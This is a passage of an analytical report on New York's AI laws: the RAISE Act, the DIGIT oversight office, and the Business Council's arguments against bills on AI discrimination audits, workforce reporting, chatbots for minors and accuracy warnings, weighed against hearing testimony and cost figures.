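The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 and said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened registration for large developers on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

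No court challenge to the act was publicly known by early December 2026, though a company might see little reason to sue before the law applies to it. Congress could also override the act. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws on the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Such a law would probably suspend the RAISE Act.

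At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill that would go further, the RAISE Act 2.0. It would bring back two ideas that the original bill lost in the negotiations with Hochul. Coverage would again depend on spending, this time more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. DIGIT could also limit the computing power that a developer uses for training, StateScoop reported. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January because the legislature's two-year session ends with 2026.

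### How much of this was lobbying

The final law is close to what AI companies had requested, which is the best evidence that lobbying worked. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes by arguing that companies needed uniform state laws. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors' announcement, says that opponents spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill. It gives no breakdown, and the known contracts and advertisements total less than that, though this total excludes the large companies' own lobbyists.

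The opponents wanted different things. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network unsuccessfully asked for a veto. The companies that asked for the text of California's law got most of it, and at least two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to have been content. Both expressed support for the law, according to Wikipedia's article on the act, and Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said that New York's and California's laws "should inspire Congress to build on them."

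Hochul had reasons of her own to choose SB 53. It was already law in the state where many of the developers are based, another Democratic governor had signed it, and she could present the two laws as a "unified benchmark" while Congress did nothing. Lobbying is still part of the explanation, because SB 53 had itself changed significantly at the request of AI developers, according to Route Fifty. By copying it, Hochul also brought in concessions that the industry had won in Sacramento.

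Federal pressure is a weaker explanation for the rewrite. Hochul sent her draft two days before Trump signed the executive order. She may well have seen the order coming, since the White House's plans were already public, but it also gave her a political reason to sign. On X she accused the federal government of not caring whether people were safe from AI, and said that she did. Most plausibly, lobbying helped persuade her to narrow the bill, and California's law determined the form of the narrower version. The Business Council took no known public part in the rewrite, so none of this can be credited to it.

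That December, the Business Council campaigned publicly against the New York Health Information Privacy Act, which would have restricted what companies do with people's health information. Hochul vetoed the bill the same month, which was exactly what the Council had asked for. But dozens of other groups had also asked for a veto, and Hochul may have had her own doubts about the bill, so it is hard to say how much difference the Council made.

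The health bill also mattered to far more of the Council's members than the RAISE Act did, since hospitals, insurers and small firms with wellness apps may all hold health information. After the veto, the legislature passed another version of the health privacy bill in 2026.

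## The Business Council's arguments against other AI bills

The Business Council has published at least six memos against AI bills other than the RAISE Act. Most of these would affect businesses that use AI as well as the companies that build it. The most ambitious is the New York AI Act, by Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblywoman Michaelle Solages. It aims to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, mainly those that play a substantial part in deciding who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care.

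The bill would put duties on developers, which build such systems, and on deployers, the businesses that use them. Print A, the New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), would require deployers to give people five business days' notice before using AI in such a decision, let them choose a human decision-maker instead, and offer an appeal. Developers and deployers would both need regular independent audits. The Business Council opposed this print in an April 2026 memo, *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* (2026). Its main objections also appear in its memos on the other bills.

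| Bill | What it would do | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated hiring tools (A.7244-A, about 2022) | Set conditions for selling and using software that screens job applicants | No sign that it became law |
| New York AI Act (S.1169/A.8884) | Require notice, appeals and audits for AI used in important decisions about people | Passed the Senate in 2025 and again in 2026; no known Assembly vote |
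| AI workforce reports (S.8706-B/A.9581-B) | Make larger employers report each year on how AI affects their staffing | Passed both houses in June 2026; no known decision by Hochul |
| Chatbot features for minors (S.9051/A.10379) | Ban chatbot features considered unsafe for children | Hochul signed an amended version on October 28, 2026 |
| Accuracy notices (S.934-A/A.3411-B) | Make generative AI systems warn users that their output may be wrong | Hochul vetoed it in November 2026 |
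| Chatbots posing as licensed professionals (S.7263) | Make chatbot owners liable for advice that only a licensed person may give | No known final vote |

### Whether existing law is enough

The Business Council's first objection to the New York AI Act is that discrimination is already illegal, whether a person or a computer does it. Its memo quotes the attorney general's office, which testified that it was watching how companies use AI and "engaging in enforcement where necessary." That testimony supports the claim that existing law applies to AI, but not that existing law is enough. The memo also goes too far in saying that the bill doesn't try to fill any gaps.

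The bill's supporters were most convincing when they described how people often don't know when AI has made a decision about them. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) summarizes a Senate hearing held that January. It is the sponsor's account and is critical of the industry witnesses, but it records their arguments in detail. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center testified that people can't exercise their rights without knowing how a system was used.

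Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, told senators about a hospital patient who lost her opioid prescription after a database flagged her as a likely addict. The system had confused her records with her dog's. This was an error rather than discrimination, but the patient had no notice or appeal that could have revealed it. The New York AI Act would provide for both notice and appeals.

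Some supporters also said that existing law fails because an algorithm has no intent to discriminate. This argument is weaker, since people can often challenge hiring and housing practices over their effects alone. The Business Council had made the same point in its earlier memo on hiring software, *A.7244-A (Joyner)*, which noted that applicants had been able to challenge screening tests on this basis since 1978 and that employers had "long had the burden" of proving that their tests were valid.

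In that memo, the Business Council also argued that screening software reduces bias because it ignores names, ages and club memberships. But software can discriminate without that information. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York State Conference described a jobs program for low-income communities whose AI system learned that some applicants had been late to work. It began to favor people who lived near the office, which excluded many in Queens and the Bronx. Pena (2026), in *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions*, made a better case for the software on behalf of the Partnership for New York City, another business group. Pena argued that companies can document what goes into an AI system and then find and correct its biases, which is harder to do with a manager's private judgment. But someone has to check for those biases, which is the purpose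 of the audits that both groups oppose.

The Business Council used a similar argument against the workforce reports, calling them redundant in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* because Congress would probably soon override state AI rules. Congress had not done so by early December, and the House draft published in June targeted state laws on developing AI models, not employers' reports on their staffing.

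New York already collects some of this information. Employers planning large layoffs must file a notice that includes a checkbox for automation, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The bill would add changes that a layoff notice would mostly miss. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), employers would also report reduced hours, new jobs, and positions they chose not to refill because of AI.

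The Business Council's argument was stronger on chatbots for minors. New York's law on AI companions, which requires safeguards and notices, had been in effect for less than six months when the Business Council wrote *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, and the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce it. Waiting would have shown how well the first law worked, but children would have gone without the additional protections in the meantime.

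### Lawsuits and the burden of proof

Print A of the New York AI Act let anyone harmed by a violation sue. If the defendant asked a court to dismiss the case, the court had to presume that the AI system had broken the law and caused the harm. The defendant could rebut this presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than civil cases usually require. The Business Council called this "guilty until proven innocent."

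That description is only partly right. Print A applied the presumption to the motion to dismiss but not to the trial. The early stage still matters, as Pena explained, because the defendant would have to meet the higher standard before the two sides had exchanged evidence. A small business that failed to meet it would face a long case and might settle even if it had done nothing wrong. But the memo doesn't mention that print A awarded legal fees to whichever side won, which should discourage weak claims.

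The Business Council's main example was a Dairy Queen on Long Island whose owners faced a $6 million lawsuit for paying workers every two weeks instead of weekly. They settled for $450,000. Lawyers and fees took $305,000 of that, and each former worker who had been paid every two weeks got less than $200. The case shows how a private right of action can mostly benefit lawyers, but it concerned a wage law with a different penalty scheme. The memo's other figure, $7,027 a year in "hidden tort costs" for each New York household, comes from an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns against such lawsuits. That figure covers injury claims of every kind and isn't an estimate of the lawsuits this bill would cause.

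The sponsors dropped the private right of action from print B, which is dated May 29, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S01169*. They kept the presumption, but only for cases brought by the attorney general. Individuals may still be able to sue under the state's human rights law, which already allows private suits, because both prints make failing to take reasonable care against AI discrimination a violation of that law. The Assembly's version still included the private right of action, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S01169*.

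The Business Council raised the same objection to the bill on minors' use of chatbots, which at that stage let individuals sue for punitive damages. It wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) and other accounts of the signed law mention only suits by the attorney general, so the Council seems to have got this change. The law still includes fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

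### Definitions that cover too much

The Business Council says the New York AI Act would cover everyday business software that doesn't make important decisions. Print A of the bill excluded much of this software, including spreadsheets, spellcheckers and databases that don't materially affect anyone's rights or welfare. It also excluded internal systems that aren't a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The Council's memo describes deployers as "any and all businesses" that use AI to improve their services or marketing. The bill's definition is similar, but the audits apply only to deployers of high-risk systems.

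The definition of "high-risk" is more open to criticism. A system counts if it is "capable of altering the outcome" of a consequential decision, even when a person has the final say. The sponsors have a good reason for this, since software that rejects most résumés before anyone reads them has a large effect on who gets hired. But Pena pointed out that a company using AI to flag possible fraud or sort customer complaints might not know in advance whether the system was high-risk. Print B kept the definition's wording unchanged.

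The chatbot bill's definitions were even broader. The Business Council objected to a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me" with minors, which would have made it unlawful for a shopping assistant to tell a minor "I found three options for you." It also warned that the bill would cover tutoring software and "effectively ban" minors from using essential tools. Although the bill prohibited features, banning one this basic could have had much the same effect as banning access.

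The later version that Hochul signed keeps the same broad description of a chatbot but calls it a "covered AI companion," according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post that quotes the bill. The signed version exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, for research or technical assistance, or for a business's internal use. Chatbots for customer service and for research or technical assistance must also be unable to discuss anything else. A narrow homework helper might qualify as research assistance, but a general-purpose tutor probably would not.

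The Business Council had also objected that checking every user's age would mean collecting sensitive data from adults. The law still requires age checks, but companies must offer a method that doesn't need government identification and must delete the data afterward, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The Business Council had its clearest success on this point with the accuracy-notice bill, although others made the same case. In *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, it complained that the warning would apply to image generators and creative writing tools, where accuracy often has no meaning. Hochul gave a similar reason for vetoing the bill, Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. She called the bill "inflexible" and said it might violate free-speech protections by covering artistic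 work. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had lobbied the governor on it.

The bill's two sponsors had a personal reason for it, since Meta's AI system generated false sexual harassment allegations against them and other state legislators in 2024. Some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, already show a warning on the screen, so the bill would mainly have affected companies that put their warnings elsewhere.

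The workforce bill would require employers to estimate how many workers they had displaced or hired "due in full or in part" to AI. The Business Council argued that employers can't separate AI's effects from those of ordinary restructuring or a weak economy. Senator George Borrello made the same point on the Senate floor, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). He asked whether using ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone would count.

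This is a strong objection to treating the results as exact, especially when companies that don't report face a fine of $500 a day. It is a weaker objection to collecting estimates, since employers know more than the state does about why they left a position empty. The bill passed the Senate 38 to 22 and the Assembly 105 to 35. In September legislators were still urging Hochul to act on it, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

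### What an audit would cost

The Business Council argues that small businesses can't afford the audits in the New York AI Act. It cites Danny Manimbo of Schellman, an auditing firm, who told the January hearing that a first audit costs $20,000 to $50,000 and later ones cost about $20,000.

Under print A, a deployer would need its first audit within six months of starting to use a high-risk system, a second within a year of submitting the first, and another every two years after that. A deployer that used all the time allowed would therefore have three audits in its first five years, after about 6, 18 and 42 months. At Manimbo's prices, these would cost roughly $60,000 to $90,000 in total, or $12,000 to $18,000 a year. A developer would need an audit every year, so its five audits over the same period would cost about $100,000 to $130,000.

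These totals are for one system. Print A seems to require separate audits for each high-risk system, because each audit must examine whether the business took reasonable care with "such high-risk AI system." The bill lets one risk management policy cover several systems but has no similar provision for audits. A deployer with three systems could therefore pay $180,000 to $270,000 over five years.

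Manimbo's price, however, was for a different kind of audit, certification under ISO 42001, which is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. One certification can cover several systems, so a business with three might not pay three times as much. But ISO 42001 doesn't regulate what a system produces, whereas print A required deployers to have each system's accuracy and reliability checked. Print A didn't state that the certification would be enough. The cost of the audits the Business Council opposed is therefore unknown, and could have been higher than its own figure.

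Manimbo's price is more relevant to Print B, which accepts a satisfactory ISO 42001 audit. Print B also lets a business use an employee as its auditor if an outside audit would cost more than 1% of the business's market value. This would help businesses worth less than $2 million if an audit costs $20,000, and those worth less than $5 million if it costs $50,000. The Business Council was most worried about these businesses, though they would still need an employee who could do the audit.

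An expense of $18,000 a year is minor for a hospital or a bank, but it could easily outweigh the benefit of the software for a restaurant that uses AI to screen job applicants. Gonzalez called the price reasonable for systems that materially affect people's lives. That is a fair view of the risk, but it doesn't make the price affordable for the restaurant. The restaurant could stop using the software, which the Business Council fears but some supporters might prefer.

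### Whether there are enough auditors

The Business Council also claims that "no accredited firms" exist to do the audits. But Manimbo, the witness whose prices it quotes, had testified at the same hearing that Schellman was one of the first firms accredited to certify companies under ISO 42001, and that other accredited bodies were already conducting audits.

Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which supports the bill, testified that no existing framework shows whether an algorithm passes or fails. She wanted New York to write its own framework. Print B makes the audits easier to obtain, but it may also make them less useful, because an ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has sensible procedures, and the company's hiring software could still discriminate.

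The Business Council also has a well-founded complaint about who may conduct the audits. Both versions of the bill disqualify an auditor that the company has hired for any other auditing or consulting in the previous 12 months. This protects the auditor's independence, but it would exclude many firms that already know the business, and could even stop the firm that did the first audit from doing the second.

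The Business Council's warning that auditors could decide which products reach the market has less support. The first audit is due up to six months after a system goes into use, so a business wouldn't need an auditor's approval to start using it. Print A made it unlawful to use a high-risk system without an audit confirming reasonable care, which might have let an auditor force a system off the market later, but Print B drops that clause.

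### Where it offered changes

The Business Council was most willing to negotiate over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, it proposed four amendments:

- an exemption for AI tools that licensed professionals use or supervise
- a ban on impersonating a professional, in place of the broader ban on giving advice that would count as unlicensed practice
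- protection from liability for chatbots that disclose that they are AI and never claim to have a license
- a possible safe harbor for chatbots that also refer users to a professional

The first change would let doctors keep using AI to draft notes, which the bill was not meant to stop. The second and third would change what the bill does. A person without a license who prescribes treatment breaks the law even if they admit they are not a doctor, and the Business Council wanted a more lenient rule for chatbots. There is a case for this, because people get useful health information from chatbots that are never presented as doctors. But the amended bill would no longer cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, as long as it was honestly labeled.

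The Business Council asked the sponsors of the accuracy notice bill to exclude internal business tools and link the penalties to actual harm. The bill set a penalty of $1,000 per user for each violation, so a missing notice on a service with a million users could in theory cost $1 billion. The Council also recommended Colorado's rule, which requires no disclosure when it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI. That rule addresses a different problem, since someone can know they are using a chatbot and still not realize it invents facts. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, the bill's Assembly sponsor, told Campbell that he hoped to reach a compromise with Hochul in 2027.

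The Business Council offered no specific amendments to the New York AI Act or the workforce bill. It said that the chatbot bill for minors "cannot be amended" to meet its goals without seriously harming the state's economy and children's education. The legislature did amend that bill, and made some of the changes that the Business Council had suggested in its memo.

### An alliance with Bores on outdated laws

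Alex Bores, who sponsored that chatbot bill in the Assembly, was the Business Council's ally in its project to use AI to find outdated laws. The project gave Bores a chance to show that he supported some uses of the technology.

The project also carries less risk than the systems covered by the New York AI Act. If the AI wrongly listed a useful law as obsolete, the legislature would still have to vote to repeal it, and lawyers could catch the mistake first. An AI system can find a reference to an agency that no longer exists, but deciding whether an old labor rule is "junk" or a protection workers still need is a political judgment. There is little public information on how the project would tell the two apart, or whether it has led to any repeals.
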